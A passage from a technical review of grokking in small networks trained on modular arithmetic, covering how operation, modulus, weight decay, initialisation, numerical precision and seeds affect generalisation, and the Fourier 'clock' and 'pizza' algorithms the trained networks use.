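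Experiments with prime moduli also provide indirect evidence about composite moduli, because for nonzero residues, division modulo 97 is subtraction modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. This equivalence covers 9,216 of the 9,312 cells in Power and colleagues' division table, the best-known example of grokking. The other 96 cells have a numerator of zero.

### Is multiplication slower than addition?

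Under the renaming argument, multiplication modulo p should be about as hard as addition modulo p − 1 if the table leaves out zero. Power and colleagues tested the corresponding prediction for subtraction and division modulo 97 and found that both needed about the same amount of data.

Truong and colleagues found a large difference in speed. They trained what they describe as an identical transformer on multiplication for four primes, with five seeds each, and all 20 runs generalised:

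| Modulus | Addition, steps to generalise | Multiplication, steps to generalise | Ratio | Ratio of the delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 2,336 | 4,480 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 67 | 2,079 | 4,440 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 89 | 1,957 | 4,040 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 97 | 1,686 | 3,920 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

The delay between memorising and generalising is reported to be about 3.5 times as long for multiplication as for addition, but this is true only at modulus 97. The ratio is larger there mainly because the networks took longer to memorise, and subtracting similar memorisation times from two unequal totals increases their ratio. The difference that needs explaining is in the total time to generalise, which was about twice as long for multiplication at every modulus.

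Truong and colleagues suggest that multiplication tables have a richer structure and need larger weights to memorise. At modulus 97, the squared weight norm at memorisation was about 9,600 for multiplication and 3,900 for addition. But apart from zero, a multiplication table is an addition table with the numbers renamed. The larger norm therefore doesn't explain why the two operations give different results, and it needs explaining itself.

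Products with zero could make multiplication look slower to generalise than it is, but this explanation seems unlikely. The paper does not say whether the multiplication tables include zero. If they do, zero fills 2% of the cells at modulus 97, so a network that had mastered all the other products but got these wrong would score about 98%, below the 99% threshold for generalisation. However, the zero cells should be easy to learn, since the training set contains dozens of them and they all have the same answer. Zero also fills a larger share of the table at modulus 53, almost 4%, yet the ratio is smallest there.

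The modulus after renaming is another possible cause. The four multiplication tasks correspond to addition modulo 52, 66, 88 and 96, all even. At these moduli, fewer than half of the frequencies give every residue its own angle, so a network that starts from random weights might take longer to settle on a useful set. The share of such frequencies is smallest at 66 and 96, which also have the two highest ratios in the table, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

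A difference in the code is also worth ruling out as an explanation. When Truong and colleagues added an equals sign to the input for addition, the squared norm at memorisation rose from about 3,700 to 5,600, so seemingly minor details can affect the quantity they use to explain the delay.

Training one program on multiplication modulo 97 without zero, addition modulo 96 and addition modulo 97 would distinguish most of these explanations. The first two are the same task, so any consistent difference between them would have to come from the program. If both took longer than the third, the composite modulus would be responsible. If all three took equally long, zero would be the most likely cause of the original result.

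Hampton and colleagues' results give no sign that multiplication is especially hard. Their accelerated transformer learned multiplication modulo 113 in all ten runs, even though its starting embeddings arranged the residues in their order for addition, which should have helped little with products. They did not train an unmodified network on the same task for comparison.

The same network learned subtraction modulo 113 in only one run out of ten. Turning a − b into an addition requires renaming b as −b while leaving a unchanged. A transformer uses the same embedding for a symbol in either position, so it cannot treat the two operands differently without using their positions. Multiplication can be equivalent to addition when subtraction is not, because the same renaming works for both operands.

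### Large moduli and digits

The standard design becomes impractical when the modulus is very large. For the largest modulus in recent experiments, 974,269, the addition table has nearly a trillion cells, and a network of width 128 with one symbol per residue would need about 125 million parameters for its embeddings alone. Researchers therefore have to train on a tiny sample of the table and often represent the numbers in another way.

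In *Machine Learning for Modular Multiplication*, Lauter, Li and colleagues (2024) studied a problem from cryptography. They chose a secret factor s and trained a transformer on examples of a and a × s modulo p, with numbers written as strings of digits in bases such as 7, 8, 9 and 11. For primes from 83 to 293, the transformer mostly scored 0% on values of a held out from training.

The model's errors were hardly smaller than those of random guessing. Its answers were off by an average of 0.30 to 0.33 of the modulus, and two numbers chosen at random from the same range differ by about 0.33 of the modulus on average. Adding layers helped only at the smaller moduli.

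These moduli are not much larger than 113, so size is not the main reason for the failure. With s fixed, the data cover only one row of the multiplication table, which contains at most p examples. A held-out cell in a full table shares symbols with many other cells, but a single row has no such links, so the network has to learn the rule from the digits alone.

Lauter and colleagues also stopped training if the validation loss rose for five epochs in a row. This rule would probably have ended Power and colleagues' division run long before the model generalised. Lauter and colleagues' experiment shows that their model did not learn the task under this procedure, but it is weak evidence about whether longer training would have worked.

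### Sums of many numbers

Adding more numbers makes the task harder in a different way. The sum of two residues wraps round the modulus at most once, whereas the sum of 64 residues wraps about 32 times on average, and changing any one of them changes the answer. The number of possible inputs also grows exponentially, with about 850 billion possible sequences of eight residues modulo 31.

In 2025, Eshika Saxena and colleagues proposed making some training examples easier by replacing numbers with zeros. Their program picks how many positions to fill, favouring nearly full inputs, and sets the rest to zero. On average, this reduces the number of times the sum wraps around the modulus by about a third. The network can apply what it learns from the short sums to the long ones.

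Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, point out that training inputs with many zeros differ from the test inputs, which rarely contain many. They change some of the answers instead. For a random share of the training examples, between 10% and 40%, they train the model to give the sum modulo a multiple of the original modulus. Suppose the modulus is 97, the multiple is 4 × 97 = 388, and the numbers add up to 350. The ordinary answer is 59, after three wrap-arounds, while the auxiliary answer is 350, with no wrap-around because the sum is less than 388.

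The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on new inputs for both methods, after training on a million examples with one symbol per residue:

| Numbers to add | Modulus | Zeros in the inputs | Auxiliary modulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31 | 98.6 | 99.4 |
| 8 | 97 | 74.9 | 90.1 |
| 8 | 257 | 0.5 | 34.0 |
| 32 | 31 | 38.7 | 96.5 |
| 32 | 97 | 1.0 | 62.2 |
| 32 | 257 | 0.3 | 12.6 |

The auxiliary modulus helps in every case, but accuracy still falls steeply as the modulus rises with the number of training examples held constant. This agrees with Ootani's result at much larger moduli.

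The argument about mismatched inputs is less certain than the improvement. Kikuchi and colleagues prove that a network that does badly on inputs without zeros will do badly on a test made up mostly of such inputs. This does not show that training with zeros causes the errors. They also found that the method with zeros often fails after small changes to the network, such as removing the constants added in each layer, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the mismatch causes this sensitivity. They trained every network for ten epochs, so those with 100,000 examples took only 4,000 steps, a tenth as many as those with a million. Poor results from the smaller datasets may therefore reflect too little training as well as too little data.

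For still larger moduli, both methods represent each residue as a point on a circle. With modulus q, the network receives each number x as the angle 2πx/q and outputs an angle. The inputs therefore already have the circular arrangement that a network given arbitrary symbols has to learn. With 128 numbers modulo 974,269 and a million examples, the auxiliary method came within 5% of the modulus on 97.0% of test inputs. The method with zeros scored 9.5%, about the same as guessing, and needed ten million examples to reach 93.9%. The paper's abstract gives these percentages for 64 numbers and a tenth of the data, but its table of results gives them for 128.

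A tolerance of 5% is generous, since at modulus 974,269 it accepts any answer within about 48,700 of the right one. Under this measure the modulus has almost no effect on accuracy. With 16 numbers and a million examples, the method with zeros scored between 92% and 94% at every modulus from 257 to 974,269. With 128 numbers it scored below 12% at all of them. Once the network works with angles and only has to be roughly right, the task is to add positions on a circle, and its difficulty depends on how many numbers are added rather than on how many distinct positions there are.

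Splitting a long calculation into short ones avoids some of these difficulties. Ootani trained one small transformer on multiplication modulo 10 and another on addition modulo 10, with 80 examples each, and chained them to compute a × b + c × d. At a weight decay of 0.1, the chain succeeded with all ten seeds and averaged 89% accuracy. A single network trained on 160 examples of the whole calculation never succeeded, even when Ootani trained it to write out the intermediate results. Those 160 examples covered only 1.6% of the possible inputs, while 80 examples covered 80% of each two-number table. Some of the chained networks had partly memorised their tables. One chain was 97% accurate when the pair of intermediate products was in the adder's training data, and 10% accurate when it was not.

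## How weight decay, initialisation, seed and numerical precision change the outcome

In the formula fitted to Kataria's sweep of perceptrons, raising the weight decay about ninefold makes up for halving the training data. Across the whole sweep, going from 30% to 97% of the table shortened the time by a factor of 11, and raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 3 shortened it by a factor of 9. Changing both at once can therefore hide an effect of the data or produce a false one. The initial weights, the optimiser, the seed and numerical rounding can also change the outcome.

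### The working range of weight decay

Power and colleagues compared nine ways of training on the composition of permutations in S5, with 100,000 steps for each. Every method fitted the training set within 10,000 steps, so they differed in how well they generalised. Weight decay helped most, more than halving the data needed. Pulling each weight towards its initial value instead of towards zero worked almost as well, so a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit. Adding noise to the updates or the weights also helped. The learning rate had to be within a range of about one order of magnitude. The saving in data may be different for addition, since all these tests used permutations.

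Manir and Rupa measured the working range of weight decay for addition modulo 97. They trained on 20% of the addition table, with three seeds per weight decay value, for up to 400,000 steps. The third column, calculated from their settings, gives the fraction by which a weight shrinks at each step if it receives no gradient.

| Network | Weight decay | Loss per step (parts per million) | Runs that generalised | Mean delay (steps) |
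|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 0.00001 | 3 | 0 of 3 | – |
| Perceptron | 0.00005 | 15 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| Perceptron | 0.0001 | 30 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| Perceptron | 0.0005 | 150 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
| Perceptron | 0.001 | 300 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| Perceptron | 0.002 | 600 | 0 of 3 | – |
| Transformer | 0.01 | 10 | 0 of 3 | – |
| Transformer | 0.1 | 100 | 3 of 3 | 202,667 |
| Transformer | 0.5 | 500 | 3 of 3 | 35,333 |
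| Transformer | 1 | 1,000 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 |
| Transformer | 2 | 2,000 | 3 of 3 | 65,333 |
| Transformer | 5 | 5,000 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 |

Manir and Rupa conclude that the transformer needs weight decay 5,000 times as strong as the perceptron's. Most of that factor comes from how the two training setups scale weight decay. The transformer used AdamW, which multiplies the decay by the learning rate, here 0.001. The perceptron used gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.03 and momentum, which increases the decay's effect about tenfold. When decay is measured as the fraction of each weight removed per step, the two best values differ by a factor of only 17, and both networks start to generalise reliably somewhere between 10 and 100 parts per million.

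The working ranges of weight decay do differ at the upper end. The perceptron could not fit even its training set at a weight decay of 0.002, twice its best value. The transformer still worked at the highest value in the sweep, probably because AdamW rescales small gradients, which lets them counteract strong decay. Manir and Rupa describe the working range as narrow, which fits the perceptron much better than the transformer.

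Ootani found that both too little and too much weight decay hurt a transformer with 11,856 parameters trained on addition modulo 10. The share of successful runs was 20% without weight decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1. A weight decay of 1 is standard for larger transformers, but it stopped this one from learning at all.

### Comparing architectures and activation functions

The effect of weight decay can also be mistaken for an effect of the architecture. Correcting the settings reduced Manir and Rupa's ratio of mean transformer delay to mean perceptron delay from 2.18 to 1.11 (50,800 steps against 45,600). Even that small gap is uncertain, because the transformer's delays had a standard deviation of 22,565 steps over five seeds, so the difference between the means is only about half its standard error.

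The two networks used different optimisers and learning rates, although Manir and Rupa call these settings matched. The transformer had one layer and the perceptron had four. The perceptron also ignores the order of the operands from the start, while the transformer has to learn to ignore it. The comparison therefore shows that these two training recipes take about equally long, but it cannot isolate the effect of attention.

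Their later ratio of 1.90, which uses the best weight decay for each network, has another weakness. They picked 5 for the transformer because three runs at that value had a mean delay of 24,000 steps, but with five seeds the mean was 50,800. The setting with the best average over three runs was probably best partly by luck, so its performance needs checking on new seeds.

The ranking of activation functions changed with the settings too. An activation function is the rule a layer applies to each number after multiplying by its matrix. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, GELU is a smooth version of ReLU, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Manir and Rupa tested all three in four-layer perceptrons, with five seeds each:

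| Activation | Learning rate 0.01, weight decay 0.002, width 256 | Learning rate 0.03, weight decay 0.0005, width 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, mean delay 45,600 |
| ReLU | 2 of 5, mean delay 266,000 | 5 of 5, mean delay 196,800 |
| Tanh | 3 of 5, mean delay 242,667 | 2 of 5, mean delay 188,000 |

GELU was the worst choice under the first settings and the best under the second. Three settings changed at once, but weight decay is the likely cause. In the weight decay sweep, which used the learning rate and width of the second column, a weight decay of 0.002 was enough to stop GELU networks from fitting the training set.

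Four-layer perceptrons can generalise without extra stabilising connections, although Manir and Rupa conclude that deeper networks need them. The same failure occurred in their test of depth, where two-layer perceptrons generalised in four runs of five, four-layer ones in none, and eight-layer ones with the extra connections in three. But the four-layer networks in that test used GELU with the settings in the first column. With the settings in the second column, plain four-layer GELU networks generalised in every run.

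### Initial weights and the weight norm

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues explain grokking by the size of the weights. As the weight norm increases, training loss falls and then stays low (an L shape), while held-out loss falls and then rises again (a U shape). A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training set at once, but it generalises only after weight decay has slowly reduced the norm to the intermediate range where held-out loss is low.

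In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) multiplied the initial weights by a constant and kept the data, architecture and regularisation fixed. They trained perceptrons with one hidden layer on 70% of the addition table for modulus 113. The networks grokked when the multiplier was above about 0.4 and generalised without much delay when it was below. Networks with unscaled weights (a multiplier of 1) therefore grokked, although Nanda and colleagues' transformers showed almost no delay with the same share of the table. Part of this difference comes from the definition of grokking. Manning-Coe and colleagues count a run as grokking if it takes more than twice as long to generalise as to fit the training set, so a fairly short delay qualifies.

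Manir and Rupa looked for a fixed norm at which networks generalise. They recorded the root-mean-square weight in five networks of width 512, with one seed each, and found an average of 0.0219 when the networks generalised. The two transformers had values of 0.0254 and 0.0160, so the values agree only loosely. Recording the norm also doesn't establish whether it causes generalisation or merely falls at the same time.

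For that, Truong and colleagues intervened on the norm in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They first measured the norm at which freely trained networks generalised. They then trained copies with the same initial weights and split, and from a point after memorisation they rescaled all the weights at every step to hold the total norm at a chosen multiple of that value. The table gives the median time to 90% held-out accuracy for modulus 59, with 16 seeds per cell:

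| Held norm, relative to the usual value | Perceptron (steps) | One-layer attention model without layer normalisation (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | – |

Networks held above the usual norm generalised late, so a high norm delays generalisation but does not prevent it. No perceptron held at 1.30 generalised within 20,000 steps, and Truong and colleagues at first thought the norm had prevented it. Perceptrons held at 1.30 did generalise when training was extended to 30,000 steps.

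The effect of a larger norm probably doesn't come from the learning rate, even though a larger norm makes each training step smaller relative to the weights. Raising the norm from 0.85 to 1.15 makes the relative steps about 26% smaller and the perceptron nine times slower, whereas an eightfold change in the learning rate never changed the time by more than a factor of about 3.3.

Holding the weight norm low sped up generalisation about as much as stronger weight decay would have, so only the delays at high norms are clearly separate from the effects of ordinary regularisation. Holding the norm fixed had only a weak effect in a model with layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers passed between layers, because the size of most weights no longer affected the output.

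Truong and colleagues also tried starting with smaller weights, as Manning-Coe and colleagues did, but found no lasting benefit. The strength of the weight decay probably explains the disagreement. Truong and colleagues used a weight decay of 1, strong enough to remove the effect of a network's initial norm within a few thousand steps, while Manning-Coe and colleagues used only 0.00003. The initial scale should matter most when weight decay is weak.

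### Grokking without weight decay

Power and colleagues' division run generalised without any weight decay. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with nearly the same settings and tracked the norm of its output layer. After the network fitted the training set, this norm grew quickly. The training loss then spiked, the network got some training answers wrong again, and the norm levelled off before the cycle restarted. Thilak and colleagues call each cycle a slingshot. Networks without explicit regularisation generalised almost exclusively at the start of a slingshot.

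Thilak and colleagues could switch slingshots off by increasing ε, a small constant in Adam. Adam divides each gradient by a running average, and adds ε to that average to avoid dividing by zero. Small values of ε gave more slingshots and earlier grokking. With the largest value, 0.00001, the network had no slingshots and had not generalised after 500,000 steps. Gradient descent without Adam's rescaling never produced slingshots. Thilak and colleagues suspected that slingshots arise where the loss surface is sharply curved.

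Later work traced them to a rounding error. Let m be the margin, meaning the correct answer's score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other scores. The cross-entropy loss on a pair is then

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

In the usual 32-bit number format, adding anything below about 0.00000006 to 1 gives exactly 1. Once m, the correct score's margin over the wrong ones, passes about 16.6, e^(−m) falls below that threshold and the computed loss is exactly zero. The gradient on the correct score is also zero, but the wrong scores still receive small gradients. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this softmax collapse. Networks tend towards it because, once every training answer is right, scaling up all the scores lowers the loss without changing any answer.

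Prieto and colleagues trained perceptrons without weight decay on addition modulo 113. When they trained on 40% of the addition table, held-out accuracy stayed at chance. With more data, it rose until softmax collapse set in, which happened later when they computed the loss in 64-bit precision. Manually setting the gradient on the correct score to zero stopped progress in much the same way. When they replaced the exponential in the loss with a function that grows more slowly, the network generalised from 40% of the table without weight decay, while its weight norm increased. The first result alone could have been mistaken for a lack of data.

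That last experiment changed the loss function and also prevented the rounding error, so either change could be responsible. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, prevented the rounding error without changing the loss mathematically. They rearranged the standard formula so that a computer never adds e^(−m) to 1 directly, and slingshots disappeared.

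They attribute the spikes to the way Adam scales its steps. When every pair in a batch is past the limit, the gradients almost vanish, and Adam's running average of their size decays towards zero. Weight decay or the leftover gradients on the wrong scores then pull a few pairs back below the limit, where their gradients suddenly return. Adam divides these gradients by the tiny average and takes a very large step. This probably also explains why ε matters. At the default of 10^(−8), Adam keeps taking nearly full-sized steps up to a margin of about 18, beyond the limit of 16.6, whereas at 10^(−5) the steps start to shrink at a margin of about 11.5.

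Whether the spikes help depends on the network. With a weight decay of 1 on addition modulo 31, the corrected loss raised average held-out accuracy from 94% to 100% and sped up grokking on all five seeds. Without weight decay, on a² + b² modulo 97, a spike cut held-out accuracy from 61% to 23% under the standard loss, while networks with the corrected loss reached 85%. Barron and colleagues argue that slingshots look helpful in networks that have layer normalisation before the output and no weight decay. In these networks, each spike enlarges the weights without changing the scores, which makes later steps relatively smaller, like a reduction in the learning rate. Rounding error may therefore have contributed to the late generalisation in the well-known division run.

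Weight decay is evidently not necessary for grokking, and it is not sufficient either. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained perceptrons on addition modulo 31 under many learning rules, using the same data and initial weights for the runs they compared. Networks grokked with Adam and with eight other optimisers. When Adam received only the sign of each gradient, or error signals sent back through fixed random matrices, the networks fitted the training set but their held-out accuracy stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs. Sager and colleagues found that these networks kept large weights in directions that don't affect the training answers. Weight decay normally removes such weights, but a learning signal that differs from the true gradient can maintain them.

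### Seeds and rounding errors

Ootani tested whether much smaller numerical differences matter. The order in which a computer adds numbers slightly changes the rounding of the total, and that order depends on how many processor threads share the work. Ootani trained the small transformer on addition modulo 10 with 300 seeds, running each seed once with one thread and once with four. The two runs for each seed had the same data, batch order and initial weights.

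Changing from one thread to four flipped the outcome for 49 of the 300 seeds. One seed went from 80% held-out accuracy to zero, and another from 25% to 100%. The overall success rate changed little, with 74 successes on one thread and 81 on four. The 95% confidence interval for the difference (one thread minus four) runs from about −7 to +2 percentage points. In runs with a higher weight decay, moving from a CPU to a GPU flipped 19 of 100 outcomes but only changed the success rate from 86% to 85%.

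At the success rates in the thread test, two runs with different seeds would disagree about 38% of the time, while changing the thread count made runs disagree 16% of the time. In the second test, runs with different seeds would disagree about 25% of the time, and changing the processor made runs disagree 19% of the time. Repeating a run with the same seed on a different processor was therefore almost as unpredictable as picking a new seed.

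The number of runs that flip between success and failure depends on a coarse measure. A run succeeds if its test accuracy ever reaches 70%. With 80 of the 100 pairs in training, at most 20 remain for testing, so one answer can decide the result. Ootani's count of flips from changing the processor ranged from 8 to 23 as the threshold moved between 60% and 80%. Larger networks with thousands of held-out pairs may be less sensitive.

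Ootani also describes three findings that further testing overturned. Changing the thread count seemed to cut the success rate from 95% to 55%, and using a graphics processor seemed to cut it from 95% to 45%, but both effects vanished when Ootani compared many runs with matching seeds. The third finding was that the network seemed to have reached a limit, because all ten runs with about 8% of the inputs failed. More seeds could not have exposed this error, because all ten runs shared the same unsuitable settings.

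### What a comparison must hold fixed

To measure an effect of the data, an experimenter has to keep the network, initial scale, optimiser, loss formula, number format, hardware and seeds the same in every condition. The best weight decay, however, may change with the amount of data. In Kataria's sweep, for example, weight decay mattered less when data were plentiful. It is therefore safer to sweep weight decay and learning rate separately for each condition, trying the same number of values in each, and then measure the chosen settings on new seeds. The step budget should extend well beyond the slowest successful run.

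The number of seeds depends on how much the runs vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs roughly

n = 7.85 × (s₁² + s₂²) / d²

For average delays, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations across seeds in the two conditions. For success rates, each s² is q(1 − q), where q is the true success rate in that condition.

| Comparison | Seeds per condition |
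|---|---|
| Mean delays of 50,800 and 45,600 steps (transformer and perceptron, corrected settings) | 157 |
| Mean delays of 50,800 and 26,800 steps (each at its chosen weight decay) | 21 |
| Success rates of 40% and 60% | 95 |
| Success rates of 50% and 80% | 36 |

Manir and Rupa used five seeds for each of the first two comparisons, which is too few to settle which architecture is faster. It is also too few to settle whether transformers learn multiplication sooner than addition, as they found, with mean delays of 35,200 and 50,800 steps respectively. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* reports the opposite, a twofold slowdown for multiplication. Fewer runs are needed when delays vary less between seeds. In Kataria's perceptrons they typically varied by about 8%, and at that level ten seeds per condition would be enough to detect an 11% difference.

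All-or-nothing results also need fewer runs. If two conditions are the same and half of all the runs succeed, the chance that every run in one condition succeeds and every run in the other fails is one in ten with three runs per condition, and one in 126 with five.

The formula assumes that delays are spread fairly evenly around their mean, but they often are not near the edge of the working range. Four of Manir and Rupa's five two-layer perceptrons had delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth did not generalise within the training budget. The reported mean of 72,000 steps leaves out the fifth run and is far from every individual delay. The median of all five runs is 32,000 steps however long the fifth would have taken, so it is the better figure to compare.

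## What the trained networks compute

A network that has grokked addition modulo 113 correctly adds thousands of pairs that were not in its training data, so its weights must contain some general method. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed adds numbers by rotating around circles.

### Addition as rotation

If the residues modulo 7 are spaced evenly round a circle, like the hours on a seven-hour clock, each is 51.4° further round than the one before. Adding 5 means turning five steps, and seven steps lead back to the start, so the wrap-around needs no separate rule.

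A trained network represents residues modulo p as points on circles, using the coordinates of each point rather than its angle. On a circle with frequency k, the residue a is at angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, so its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). Taken in order, the residues go round this circle k times.

1. The embedding converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine these into the coordinates of the sum, using two trigonometric identities: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
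3. The last matrices compare the result with every possible answer c, using a third identity: cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here when c is the right answer.
4. The network does this for several frequencies and adds the results, so the score for c is a weighted sum of terms cos(w(a+b−c)), one for each frequency.

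Take 3 + 5 modulo 7 with frequency 1. The residue 3 has the angle 154.3° and the coordinates (−0.901, 0.434). The residue 5 has the angle 257.1° and the coordinates (−0.223, −0.975). The identities in the second step give

cos(w(3+5)) = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.62

sin(w(3+5)) = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) ≈ 0.78

These are the coordinates of 51.4°, the position of 1. The third step then gives each candidate a score:

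| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(w(8−c)) | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The highest score belongs to 1, and 8 is indeed 1 modulo 7.

### Why the network needs several frequencies

In this example, the correct answer scores 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers. At modulus 113, adjacent positions on the circle are only 3.2° apart, and the gap shrinks to 0.0015. A higher frequency doesn't widen it, because 113 is prime and every frequency therefore puts the residues in the same 113 positions in a different order. Some wrong answer is always next to the correct one. At frequency 14, for example, the closest wrong answers are eight higher and eight lower, since 8 × 14 is 112, one step short of a full turn.

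Each frequency has different near-ties, however, and this is why a combination works. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5. The table shows what happens to the wrong answers that almost tie with it on a single frequency:

| Frequency | Distance of the near-tied answer from the right one | Its total score on all five frequencies |
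|---|---|---|
| 14 | 8 | 1.40 |
| 35 | 42 | 0.12 |
| 41 | 11 | 1.29 |
| 42 | 35 | 1.49 |
| 52 | 50 | 0.11 |

The highest-scoring wrong answer is 16 away from the right one and scores 2.59, so the right answer now leads by 2.41. To increase that lead to five, a network with these five frequencies would have to multiply each cosine by about two, whereas a network with one frequency would have to multiply its cosine by about 3,200 to get the same lead. Large multipliers usually require large weights, which weight decay penalises. Pearce and colleagues give the same explanation for their 24-neuron perceptron at modulus 67, which learned the frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26. They see nothing special in those four numbers, and other runs produced other sets.

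### Four lines of evidence from one transformer

Nanda and colleagues looked for the algorithm using a discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each. At modulus 113 there are 56 different frequencies. The embeddings had appreciable strength at only six of them, and the later layers made significant use of five, called the key frequencies. Periodic patterns also appeared later in the network. For example, the attention weights of one head repeated at frequency 35, and the activations of one neuron repeated at frequency 42.

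Periodic weights could still serve some other calculation, so the researchers next checked for the trigonometric identities directly. They multiplied the two matrices that lead from the feed-forward neurons to the scores. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five key frequencies, reproduced the product with an error below 0.55% of its size. Along these directions, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations. A sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) explained 95% of the variance in the scores. That is a close fit for a formula with five adjustable numbers, because the network produces more than 1.4 million scores over the whole table.

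Single neurons provide the third line of evidence. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the feed-forward layer, products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. The neurons for each frequency also contributed to the scores almost entirely at that frequency, so the network runs five nearly separate calculations and adds the results at the end.

Finally, they removed or replaced parts of the network and measured the loss:

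| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten key directions in the feed-forward output | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Replace the scores with the fitted sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Remove the ten key directions | 5.27 |

The last figure is worse than 4.73, the loss from giving every answer the same probability. Removing any one key frequency from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. These tests are the strongest evidence, because a good fit shows only that the network resembles the formula. The slight improvements in the middle rows suggest that what the formula leaves out is mostly noise.

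The detailed analysis covers a single network, though Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results with other seeds, depths and primes. Manir and Rupa measured the embeddings of a transformer and two perceptrons that had grokked the task for modulus 97, with one seed each. Five frequencies held 98.5% of the embedding strength in the transformer and about 75% in each perceptron. One of the transformer's five was frequency zero, which is a constant, so the transformer used four waves.

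### Progress measures and the three phases

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could measure how far the algorithm had developed at earlier stages of the same run. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while accuracy stays constant.

Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the scores except a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It falls as the rotation algorithm becomes able to solve the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so deleting the five key ones should hardly affect a network that has only memorised. If excluded loss rises, the network has come to depend on the rotation algorithm even for pairs it had already memorised.

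| Phase | Epochs | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network built most of the algorithm during the 8,000 epochs when its held-out performance did not improve. The sum of squared weights fell gradually in this period and steeply in the cleanup phase that followed, so Nanda and colleagues think weight decay drives both phases.

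Accuracy jumps last because the network adds the scores from memorisation and the rotation algorithm. On a training pair, both favour the right answer. On a held-out pair, the memorised part produces scores unrelated to the right answer, and some wrong answer gets a high score by accident. In an invented example, this gives a wrong answer a lead of 10 points, while the rotation algorithm gives the right answer a lead of 8. The network still answers incorrectly, although the algorithm is nearly complete. If weight decay shrinks the accidental lead to 7, the network answers correctly. Many held-out pairs are in a similar position, so many answers become correct within a short time.

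The phases overlap. Restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, so the algorithm was still improving while the memorised part disappeared. In Pearce and colleagues' perceptron, the held-out loss improved after a short plateau at about step 45,000, just as the frequency-7 neurons began to settle into their final pattern. That improvement came at least partly from building the algorithm.

Restricted and excluded loss also can't be computed until a run has finished, because the key frequencies aren't known before then. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will come. Later researchers have still found the measures useful for describing finished runs. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) tracks restricted and excluded accuracy for a transformer at modulus 197. A few frequencies became dominant during grokking, and the embeddings formed a loop at about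 the same time.

### The clock and the pizza

The second step of the algorithm requires the network to multiply a number that depends on a by one that depends on b. An ordinary layer cannot do this directly, since it only adds weighted inputs and sets negative results to zero. Attention can multiply the two numbers because the weights it applies to one set of numbers are calculated from the inputs. Researchers disagree about whether trained transformers multiply this way.

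Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the rotation algorithm the clock and described an alternative that does not need attention to multiply. They compared a standard one-layer transformer at modulus 59 with one whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value. The second network can only add the two embeddings, so it starts from the midpoint of their positions, inside the circle.

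In the example of 3 + 5 modulo 7, the midpoint is (−0.56, −0.27), which lies in the direction 205.7°. Doubling that angle gives 411.4°, which is equivalent to 51.4°, the position of 1. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The possible answers therefore divide the disc into thin slices, which is why the method is called pizza. The network has to double the angle, which it can do approximately with absolute values because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. A layer that sets negative numbers to zero can easily produce absolute values.

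The length of the midpoint depends on how far apart a and b are, so the pizza algorithm gives different scores from the clock:

clock score = cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

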